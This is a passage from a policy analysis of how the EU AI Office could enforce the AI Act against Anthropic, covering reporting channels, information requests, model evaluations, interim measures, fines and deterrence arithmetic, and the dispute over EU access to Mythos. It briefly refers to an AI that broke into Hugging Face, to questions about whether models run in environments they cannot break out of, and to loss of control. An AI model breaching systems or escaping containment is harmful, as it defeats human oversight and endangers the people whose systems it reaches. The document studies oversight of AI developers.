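The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

These deadlines are short, but they start only after a serious incident has occurred. A filter that fails in the laboratory is not a serious incident, and neither is a decision to release the model anyway. The AI Office would learn of the bad filter from an incident report only after someone had got past it and caused harm, which for a biological weapon would be far too late. Incident reports are more useful for security, because a minor breach can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it on a larger scale.

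Commentators disagree about whether a breach during testing must be reported. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that the break-in at Hugging Face probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, from the trade body European DIGITAL SME Alliance, points out that one of the two OpenAI models was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. The Commission seems closer to the second view, since it has acknowledged that OpenAI should have reported the earlier RubyGems incident.

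The Alliance also notes that almost everything known about the Hugging Face break-in came from OpenAI. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. OpenAI had told the Commission a little earlier.

Anthropic's own staff are the AI Office's best source of information outside the company's control. Since November 2025, employees, contractors, shareholders and board members of AI companies have been able to report anonymously through the Office's whistleblower tool (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). An outside evaluator working under contract could presumably use it too. The tool is the only one of these channels likely to reveal a failed filter before the release.

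Whistleblowers have had legal protection only since August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. An engineer in San Francisco could not rely on an EU rule against retaliation, so anonymity probably matters more to them than legal protection.

Companies that build products on Claude can use a separate channel to complain to the Commission that Anthropic has infringed Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that they have to identify themselves. A company that depends on Claude may hesitate to accuse its supplier, and it would normally see the filter working only after the release.

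### Requests for information

Officials who suspect a problem will usually start with an informal dialogue. If that fails, the European Commission's first formal power is to request information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can demand the documents a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For the failed filter, that could include the raw test results and the record of who decided to go ahead.

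The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission does not need evidence of a breach before it asks.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, within a month of getting this power, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Every recipient had to answer general questions, and those with systemic-risk models also got questions about Article 55. Mätzler found the requests, titled "Simple request for information", less simple than the title suggests.

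In EU competition law, a company risks a fine for giving a false or misleading answer to a "simple" request for information, but not for ignoring it. The AI Office may be working in a similar way. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company fails to answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one.

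Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in the same Euractiv article, published on 26 August. She said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the recipients, but said that not all developers of the most advanced models had received questions, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

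On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office, that the questions on security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). She also told the German news agency dpa that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). Several Chinese companies had received binding requests as well. On 14 October, in Dublin, she announced that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules".

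Euronews published its account the same day, and some of what it reported goes beyond what Virkkunen has confirmed:

| Point | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office sent formal requests in August | Virkkunen, Mätzler | Confirmed |
| The requests cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of use | Virkkunen | Confirmed |
| OpenAI and Anthropic received requests | Virkkunen, speaking to dpa | Confirmed |
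| The requests to these two companies concern the summer's hacking incidents | Euronews | Reported |
| The AI Office had judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient | Euronews | Reported |
| The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | Reported |

It is also unclear whether Anthropic received its request on 24 August or later. If Euronews is right about the documents, officials read what Anthropic had volunteered, found it inadequate and used their formal powers to get more. That would be good evidence that the AI Office does not simply accept what companies give it. By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not announced an evaluation, an order or a fine.

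According to Virkkunen, the AI Office has asked how companies secure, test and monitor their models, which it can check fairly easily. Virkkunen has not mentioned the acceptance determination, and it is not publicly known whether the Office has asked Anthropic to defend a finding that a particular risk was acceptable, though the additional questions on Article 55 may have covered this.

### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

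The Scientific Panel can prompt the AI Office to examine a model by sending it a "qualified alert". Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may do this when it has reason to suspect that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

The panel has 60 members, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of them, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). If every seat is filled, that means 31 experts. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains. It may decide not to use them, but it must make a decision.

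The panel would be most useful after a release, when its members can try the model and read what Anthropic has published about it. Before a release, they would normally know too little about the filter to convince 31 colleagues. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but it has to substantiate that request too.

### Evaluations and access to the model

The AI Office can also test a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation on two grounds, in both cases after the office has consulted the AI Board. The office can check whether a provider complies with the Act if the information it has requested is insufficient, or it can investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. In an urgent case, the office could use the second ground to test a model without first requesting information.

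The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has governed these procedures since 10 August, allows the Commission to demand access to, among other things, a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also require Anthropic to switch off logging so that the company cannot see which weaknesses the testers are looking for.

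With access of this kind, the AI Office would no longer depend on the Model Report. Testers could measure what the model can do without the biological-weapons filter, then switch the filter on and try to get past it. They could also repeat the test that Anthropic's own testers used and check whether the company described the result fairly.

The Next Web reports that before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The office can now demand access and fine a company that refuses. But Anthropic could still argue that the Act does not yet apply to a model it has not placed on the EU market, and a dispute over this could easily outlast the weeks before a release.

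The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider their independence, including any contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. The organisations that know best how to test Anthropic's models may well have worked for Anthropic recently, but the rules do not automatically exclude them. The Commission can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. Anthropic may object to an expert's independence or qualifications but has no veto.

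### What the Commission can order

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure that the Commission may request where "necessary and appropriate":

- (a) appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- (c) restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

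"Request" is a polite word for these measures, since the Commission can fine a company that does not carry them out.

Point (a) covers only the general duties in Article 53 and the duty in Article 54 to appoint a representative in the EU. It leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk, and the omnibus did not change this. The artificialintelligenceact.eu overview and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) both describe the power more broadly than the text does, as covering a provider's obligations in general.

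The narrower reading is probably right. If the Commission could use point (a) to order a company to mitigate systemic risks, point (b)'s requirement of an evaluation would be pointless. A recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, does give some support to the broader reading. It describes requests for "appropriate measures" as a way to enforce compliance with "the obligations", without singling out any articles.

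In the case of the failed filter, the Commission could immediately order Anthropic to complete its technical documentation, which for models with systemic risk includes the results of evaluations. But to order a better filter, it would first have to evaluate the model and find serious cause for concern. Anthropic's failed test could not replace that evaluation, though it might give officials a good reason to start one.

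Point (c) has no such condition. On the wording alone, the Commission could demand that Anthropic withdraw a model without first evaluating it, but would need an evaluation before it could demand a better filter. A court would probably expect the Commission to explain why a milder measure would be inadequate. This would be easiest if Anthropic had admitted in its Model Report that the filter did not work, and much harder if the company had a plausible argument that its other protections were enough.

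The gap mainly affects how quickly the Commission can get a safeguard repaired. It does not protect Anthropic from fines, because the Commission can fine a provider for infringing Article 55 without first requesting a measure under Article 93.

None of the three points mentions pausing a training run. "Mitigation measures" in point (b) might cover a pause or limits on internal use, especially if the concern were loss of control. But the Commission would need an evaluation and a court willing to apply the Act at that stage, so Anthropic would have good grounds to resist.

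### Commitments that become binding

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting information, access or measures. If Anthropic offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk during a dialogue about measures, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its conduct, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

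A binding commitment could be the most practical way to make a voluntary safeguard enforceable. Suppose Anthropic promised not to offer the model to the general public until independent testers had failed to get past the filter for a month. Once the Commission adopted that promise in a decision, Anthropic could no longer drop it by editing a policy, as it can with the RSP. Both sides might prefer this to a long dispute, because Anthropic would avoid a finding against it and the AI Office would get a precise test that the Code does not provide.

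If Anthropic broke the commitment, the Commission could reopen the closed proceedings. It is less clear that it could fine Anthropic for the broken promise alone, because Article 101 covers failure to carry out measures the Commission has requested, and Anthropic would have offered these measures itself. The commitments could also be weak. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues yield only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office is reluctant to confront them.

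### Blocking a release in an emergency

The procedural rules of July 2026 contain the most direct tool for stopping a release. Before opening proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. These measures can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the company appears to have broken the law on a first look at the evidence.

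This avoids the problem with Article 93(1)(a), because an apparent breach of Article 55 would be enough, and it does not require an evaluation. If a whistleblower sent the AI Office the results of the failed test a week before the release, the Commission could in principle block the EU launch and investigate afterwards.

The legal basis for these rules could be challenged. The Commission adopted them under two paragraphs of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. Neither paragraph mentions interim measures, whereas the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, grants the power to order them in a separate article. Anthropic could argue that a procedural regulation cannot give the Commission a new power to block products. The Commission could reply that Article 93(1)(c) already lets it restrict a model's availability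 and that the new rule only covers urgent cases.

Before the release, Anthropic could also argue that it cannot have infringed duties that do not yet apply. If a court agreed, the Commission could act only once the model was on the market.

### Anthropic's procedural rights

Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. The response can be up to 50 pages long, not counting evidence in annexes. Anthropic would receive the documents mentioned in the findings with business secrets removed, and a small group of its outside lawyers and experts could normally see the whole file.

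Article 94 also gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, adapted to general-purpose models. A company normally gets at least ten working days to be heard before an authority takes a measure against it, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. The authority must also state its exact grounds. An order to withdraw a model would therefore usually take at least two weeks after officials decided to seek one.

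The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement or, if the infringement continues, up to five years after it ends. A request for information restarts this period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. If Anthropic released the model with the broken filter in 2027 and repaired it three months later, the Commission could still fine the company in 2032 for those three months.

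### Whether the AI Office is too small and too slow

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people, according to The Next Web. They have to cover four categories of catastrophic risk and several of the world's richest technology companies. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It is unclear whether the two figures overlap. The European Commission says the whole office has more than 125 staff, but several of its six units work on other subjects, such as robotics and health.

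Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned in May that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph agrees and adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to test leading models. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office would find it hard to act before a release, as a rough timetable shows. Suppose the Model Report arrives on release day and raises concerns about the filter. The office gives Anthropic two weeks to answer a request for information and takes one week to arrange access. Testers then need four weeks, the minimum that the Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations, and Anthropic gets two weeks to be heard. An order to improve the filter would come at least nine weeks after the release, even if officials needed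 no time to read the answers, consult the AI Board or write a decision.

The Commission has moved more slowly in practice. More than three months after the first requests for information, it was still assessing answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The first investigations under a new law are bound to take longer than later ones, and the Commission has also had to handle the dispute over testing. Christoph's account of the Digital Services Act is mildly encouraging. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and other platforms started to take the rules more seriously, although none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

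The AI Office can be effective without matching Anthropic's technical staff, because Anthropic has to run the tests, write the Model Report and justify its safeguards. Officials can concentrate on the weakest part of the company's case and hire outside experts for particular evaluations. A team of 36 could probably examine one suspicious filter properly, but it could not independently test every major model for every systemic risk. It therefore needs some indication of which model to examine.

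Late action can still be useful. Anthropic runs its Claude models on servers it controls or rents, so it could withdraw one from the EU, which would be impossible if people had already downloaded the model. An order nine weeks after release would not undo any harm done by then, but it would stop further misuse through Anthropic's own services in the EU.

The objection about speed is therefore a strong reason to doubt that the AI Office will prevent a dangerous release, but a considerably weaker reason to doubt that it could deter one. To prevent the release, officials would have to learn of the problem and act within days, which is unlikely without a whistleblower or an admission by Anthropic. Deterrence requires only a good chance of proving the infringement in the following years. Suppose the chance of action is 5 percent before the release but 40 percent over five years. To deter a company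 that weighs only its own costs, the eventual response would have to cost the company two and a half times as much as stopping. If the regulator could act only before the release, its response would have to cost the company twenty times as much as stopping.

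## What a breach would cost Anthropic in fines and lost sales

The sixth premise is that the AI Office's response would cost Anthropic more than stopping would. The response could include a fine and lead to lost sales in the EU. The AI Act caps the fine, so the lost sales could exceed it.

### The limit on fines

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so the percentage sets Anthropic's limit. That percentage is lower than the maximum under data protection law (4 percent), the Digital Services Act (6 percent) and competition law (10 percent).

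The same 3 percent limit applies to every ground for a fine, including misleading answers and refusals of access. Anthropic would therefore gain little by hiding a failed filter test, because the fine for hiding it could be as large as the fine for the infringement itself. It is unclear whether the Commission could impose up to 3 percent for each ground in the same case.

Anthropic would normally have about two months to challenge a fine in the EU's General Court, and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Article 101 gives the EU courts unlimited jurisdiction over the amount, so judges can cancel, reduce or increase it. Their review of an order to withdraw a model would be narrower, and they would probably defer to officials on some technical questions.

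A court challenge does not automatically suspend a fine or a withdrawal order. A company can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying the fine while its case continues, but under a withdrawal order it loses sales from the first day unless a judge suspends the order. Disputes over fines can last many years. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and Intel finally won its challenge in 2024, 15 years later, although by then the Commission had imposed a smaller fine for part of the same conduct.

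### How Anthropic's growth shrinks the fine

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it filed publicly for an initial public offering. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025 and $33.242 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Sacra estimates that revenue was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October.

In competition law, which uses similar wording, the "preceding" year is the one before the Commission's decision, regardless of when the infringement happened. If the same applies here, a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed 3 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or about $138 million, which equals 15 hours of revenue at October's rate.

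The maximum fine will rise sharply in January. If Anthropic earns $20 billion in the last quarter of 2026, in line with the October rate, its revenue for the year will be about $53 billion. A fine imposed in 2027 could then reach $1.6 billion, or about a week of sales at that rate.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the previous year's revenue, so it is a smaller share of current revenue for a company that is growing quickly. If revenue grows 20 percent in a year, the maximum is 2.5 percent of the current year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue will be nearly 12 times as high in 2026 as in 2025, so the maximum fine in 2026 is about 0.26 percent of that year's revenue.

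Slow enforcement would raise the maximum fine, although delay usually helps a company under investigation. If the Commission opened a case in early 2027 and decided it in 2028, the maximum would be based on Anthropic's 2027 turnover. Even if Anthropic stopped growing and its turnover that year was $80 billion, the maximum would be $2.4 billion.

Anthropic could easily afford any of these sums. Sacra reports that the company had about $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. A fine could not threaten the company's survival, so it would deter a breach only by making the breach unprofitable.

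### Lost sales in the EU

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a short news item on the company's IPO filing. A reasonable guess for the EU's share is 15% of total revenue, since that leaves more than half of foreign sales for Britain, Japan, India and everywhere else. At October's rate, Anthropic would then earn $12 billion a year in the EU, or $1 billion a month.

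The Commission would probably restrict one model and leave the others on sale. Some customers would go back to an older Claude model, some would spend less, and some would move to OpenAI or Google. If a restriction lasted six months and cut Anthropic's EU sales by 30 percent, the company would lose $12 billion × 0.5 × 0.3 = $1.8 billion, slightly more than the largest possible fine in 2027. Amazon, Google and other partners would also have to stop offering the model in the EU. Eastmoney reports that about 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through such partners.

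Anthropic has already had to withdraw models once, when a US government restriction in June 2026 led it to shut all users out of Fable and Mythos for about 19 days, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic Reveals a New Risk for AI Investors*. Its second-quarter revenue was still almost two and a half times its first-quarter revenue. This is only weak evidence that a withdrawal costs little, because such fast growth could have masked a large loss. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that government actions could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

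A longer restriction would cost more per week, because rivals would have time to release something better. Anthropic's growth slowed to 47 percent in the third quarter, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models compared less well with competitors'.

### Whether six weeks of waiting cost less than a breach

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready for release, but the biological-weapons filter needs another six weeks of work. In the earlier inequality, p × R > S, R is the fine plus any lost EU sales, and S is the revenue Anthropic loses by waiting.

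At October's rate, Anthropic earns about $9.2 billion in six weeks. Waiting would cost it only the extra revenue from the new model, because the existing ones would stay on sale. Suppose that is 10 percent, roughly what Anthropic's annualised revenue gained every six weeks between July and October. Delaying the release worldwide would then cost about $920 million, and delaying it only in the EU about $138 million. (This happens to equal the maximum fine for 2026.)

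The table shows the expected cost of a breach for three possible responses by the Commission in 2027. The last two columns show how likely each response must be for waiting to be cheaper.

| Response | Cost | Expected cost at 5% | At 20% | At 40% | Break-even, EU delay | Break-even, worldwide delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine at a tenth of the maximum | $160 million | $8 million | $32 million | $64 million | 86% | Never |
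| Maximum fine | $1.6 billion | $80 million | $320 million | $640 million | 9% | 58% |
| Maximum fine and six-month EU restriction | $3.4 billion | $170 million | $680 million | $1.36 billion | 4% | 27% |

Even a 20 percent chance of a maximum fine is enough to justify a six-week delay in the EU, because the expected fine is more than twice the cost of waiting. A worldwide delay makes financial sense only if the maximum fine is more likely than not, or if a long restriction is also a serious possibility.

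The restriction is unlikely, though, if engineers can repair the filter in six weeks. The AI Office would need at least nine weeks to order anything through its normal procedure, and the Commission would have little reason to restrict the model once the filter was repaired. For a brief gap in safeguards, the main risk to Anthropic would be the fine. The restriction would matter if the repair took much longer than planned.

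A longer repair also makes waiting more expensive. If the filter took a year to build, an EU delay would cost $1.2 billion on the same assumptions, and the combined response would have to be 35 percent likely to outweigh it. A worldwide delay would cost $8 billion, more than any response in the table would cost even if it were certain.

In these figures, a dollar of lost sales counts the same as a dollar of fines, although Anthropic saves some computing costs when it sells less. If it kept 40 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, a 23 percent chance of the maximum fine would be enough to justify a six-week worldwide delay, instead of 58 percent. But the savings may be small. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion in purchase and lease commitments falls due in the 12 months after September, or about $1.3 billion a week, whether or not a new model is on sale.

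The result depends most on the size of the fine. The Commission would probably not impose the maximum for a six-week lapse that harmed nobody, especially in its first cases, but it would have less reason to be lenient if Anthropic had knowingly committed the breach.

### Releasing late, withholding a model and offering commitments

Releasing the model in the United States first lets Anthropic avoid most of this risk without stopping. In the six-week example, it gives up $138 million, or 15 percent of the new model's revenue, and keeps the rest.

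Technology companies have delayed EU launches before. Anthropic opened its Claude website to users in the United States and Britain in July 2023 and to users in the EU in May 2024. Meta launched its social network Threads in the United States in July 2023 and waited until December to bring it to the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation.

Withholding the model from the EU permanently would cost Anthropic much more. If it reduced Anthropic's EU sales by 30 percent, the company would lose $3.6 billion a year, more than twice the maximum fine for 2027. Multinational companies would also have to use a different model in their European offices, and some might switch suppliers altogether. Delaying a European release would therefore be an inexpensive way for Anthropic to gain a few weeks, but over a year the lost sales would give it a strong reason to build the missing safeguard.

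Once the AI Office has raised a concern, Anthropic could also offer binding commitments, such as selling the model only to vetted EU customers until the filter works. If the Commission accepted, Anthropic would keep part of its European revenue. The cost would be roughly that of building the filter, plus lost sales to customers who did not pass the vetting.

All of these options reduce the pressure on Anthropic to stop scaling. The company can avoid breaking EU law by delaying only in Europe, so a fine larger than the cost of that delay is enough to change its plans there. This makes the EU rules more effective within the EU and explains why they have so little effect on what Anthropic does elsewhere.

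### Whether the fine is just a price

A company may decide to break a rule if it can calculate the cost of doing so. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an article by the law firm CMS, calls California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation "hardly a major disincentive". The EU could fine Anthropic nearly 140 times as much in 2026, but that would still be less than a day's revenue.

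Safeguards can cost Anthropic more than the fine. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Blocking all of these customers could have cost Anthropic more than the Commission could fine it in 2027.

Paying a fine would not entitle Anthropic to continue the infringement, which lasts until the company ends it, and the Commission can order it to withdraw the model. If Anthropic ignored the order, the Commission could fine it again, probably on the basis of a higher turnover. After a first decision, Anthropic could hardly claim that it didn't know what the law required, so the Commission could prove intent more easily and would have good grounds for a larger fine.

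Investors could add to the cost. In *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Lansing (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that any safety-related incident, "whether actual or perceived", could seriously damage its business. Anthropic also tells investors that regulators have used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny, and that the regulation it supports could "affect how and when we develop or release new models". The quoted passages concern regulation in general and do not mention the AI Act.

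US securities law requires listed companies to disclose legal proceedings that are material to investors. A $138 million fine might not be material by itself, but an investigation that could remove a leading model from the EU probably would be. If Anthropic told investors that a safeguard was in place when its own tests had shown otherwise, shareholders could sue.

A breach could have been especially expensive for Anthropic during its IPO. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed on 17 November, describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. Each dollar off the price would have reduced the company's proceeds by about $800 million, nearly six times the maximum fine for that year. After the sale, a lower share price would mainly hurt shareholders and employees, though it would also make raising money again more expensive for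 Anthropic.

Investors also dislike delays. When Anthropic reported slower growth for the third quarter, prediction-market estimates of its value fell by about 4 percent, according to Mowshowitz. That is $60 billion on a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the lower end of the range in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Many investors would presumably prefer a small risk of a fine to a late product.

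Shareholders would have little power to insist on it, however. Rijo reports that the seven co-founders keep 50.1 percent of the vote, and a trust elects most of the board. Managers with that much protection can accept lower sales for the sake of safety, and they can also ignore shareholders worried about an EU investigation.

Losing one of its five biggest customers could cost Anthropic more than twice the maximum fine for 2027. Those five accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, which at October's rate would average about $4 billion a year each. A finding under the AI Act might not drive such a customer away, since companies seem to switch suppliers mainly because of price, performance and competition.

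The fine alone is therefore a cost that a company could choose to bear, and it is currently low. The other costs make a deliberate breach in the EU a bad choice for a company that expects the AI Office to find out. But most of them depend on the Commission publishing a finding or ordering a withdrawal, and it has not yet done either under these rules.

### What earlier EU fines changed

The Commission and national regulators have imposed much larger fines on technology companies under other EU laws. The companies often changed their conduct only when a deadline or a further penalty forced them to.

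| Company and subject | Fine | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2004: withholding technical information from competitors | €497 million | Resisted until it lost in court in 2007, then agreed to comply |
| Google, 2017: favouring its own shopping service | €2.42 billion | Let rivals bid for places in its shopping results by the 90-day deadline |
| Meta, 2023: sending Europeans' data to the United States | €1.2 billion | Continued the transfers, which a new EU–US arrangement soon allowed |
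| Apple, 2025: restricting how app developers direct customers to other offers | €500 million | Changed its terms when the deadline for compliance expired |

Google's fine was about 3 percent of its parent company's revenue in the previous year, roughly the maximum share the AI Act allows. Google had a much stronger reason to comply with the accompanying order, because the Commission could charge up to 5 percent of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. Rivals still complained that the new arrangement did not treat them equally.

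Even daily penalties can take years to force compliance, as they did with Microsoft. The Commission began imposing them in 2006 and added another €899 million in 2008, which a court later reduced to €860 million. Microsoft's penalties for delay came to more than its fine for the original infringement.

Article 101 contains no daily penalties. A daily penalty of 5 percent of Anthropic's daily turnover would be about $11 million at October's rate, or $2 billion over six months, which is more than the maximum fine for 2027. Without daily penalties, the Commission would have to request a measure, show that Anthropic had intentionally or negligently failed to carry it out, and start the procedure for another fine. Each round would take months, and Anthropic could keep selling the model in the meantime unless an order had already removed it from the market.

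Commitments also need supervision. In 2009, Microsoft promised the Commission that it would offer Windows users a choice of web browsers, and the Commission made the promise binding. Microsoft then left the choice screen out of a Windows update for more than a year, apparently by mistake, and the Commission fined it €561 million in 2013.

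## Diplomatic costs with the EU and the United States

Besides facing fines and lost sales, Anthropic could lose the goodwill of governments, access to officials and influence over policy if it breached the Code. These losses are the diplomatic cost of a breach. Unlike a legal penalty, they can occur without a finding of infringement and have no upper limit. They are also distinct from damage to Anthropic's public reputation, which affects customers, employees and investors, because officials can lose trust in a company without the public noticing.

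Under the Code, a company loses the option of delaying most of its Model Report if the AI Office no longer considers it to be acting in good faith. The Office will probably also give the company's views less weight when reviewing the Code.

The earlier inequality can include this cost. If q is the chance that governments react badly and D is what their reaction would cost Anthropic, waiting is cheaper when p × R + q × D > S. In the six-week example, with a 20 percent chance of the maximum fine in 2027, the expected diplomatic cost (q × D) would have to exceed $600 million for a worldwide delay to be cheaper.

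### The dispute over access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Next Web, the model wrote working attack code on the first attempt in more than 83 percent of cases. Anthropic gave access only to vetted organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In the programme's first month, Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws previously unknown to the software's makers.

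Some of these flaws were in systems used by European banks and governments, but no European institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen to request access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for such AI hacking tools, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

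Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, citing short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the committee that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. She noted that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in August and said she hoped it would honour its commitments under the Code if it released Mythos to the public. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission would use its new powers to get access if it needed to.

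OpenAI saw an opportunity, and George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led its talks with the Commission, wrote to offer access to a new OpenAI model that could also find weaknesses in cyber defences. OpenAI also began contacting member states.

The Commission met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May. Anthropic then invited the Commission to arrange access to Mythos for ENISA, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would be the first EU agency to get the model.

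ENISA then waited more than three months for access. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, as Pisonero Hernández explains in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, and the two sides negotiated over how much access ENISA would get. On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model with different restrictions. Anthropic shut both off for everyone. The US government lifted the ban on 30 June, but at first only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 again, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

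On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). ENISA may use the model only for defence. It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, although it had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release.

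### What the friction cost Anthropic

Lawmakers from across the Parliament criticised Anthropic a few months before the AI Office gained its powers, and OpenAI looked more cooperative by comparison. Anthropic paid no fine and kept its right to sell in the EU. The damage to its reputation seems to have been temporary, judging by the Commission's friendly tone in September.

The pressure probably contributed to Anthropic's offer, which came less than four weeks after the hearing. But the Commission has not said whether it was decisive, as The Next Web points out, and Anthropic was expanding Project Glasswing anyway. The programme eventually included about 200 organisations, among them NATO.

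The dispute had no visible effect on scaling. Anthropic released Mythos 5 during the talks, and by the time ENISA could test it, Mythos 5.1 already existed.

ENISA got its access by agreement, and the Commission's power to evaluate models is in Article 92 of the AI Act. The Next Web, however, describes ENISA's access as an early example of the Act at work and traces it to Article 55. ENISA's testers might find a weakness in the model's protections against hacking and tell the AI Office, but they would be unlikely to come across a failed biological-weapons filter.

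### When the EU wants more access

Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos as a safeguard, and European institutions were asking it to give more users access. They had good reason, since defenders with access can repair flaws before attackers find them. But each additional user adds another way someone could misuse the model. The added risk is small for one agency with a secure system, and much larger if every bank and ministry that wants access gets it.

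The Commission also pushed for access when the US government imposed its ban in June. Regnier acknowledged that such models raise serious cybersecurity concerns, but said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

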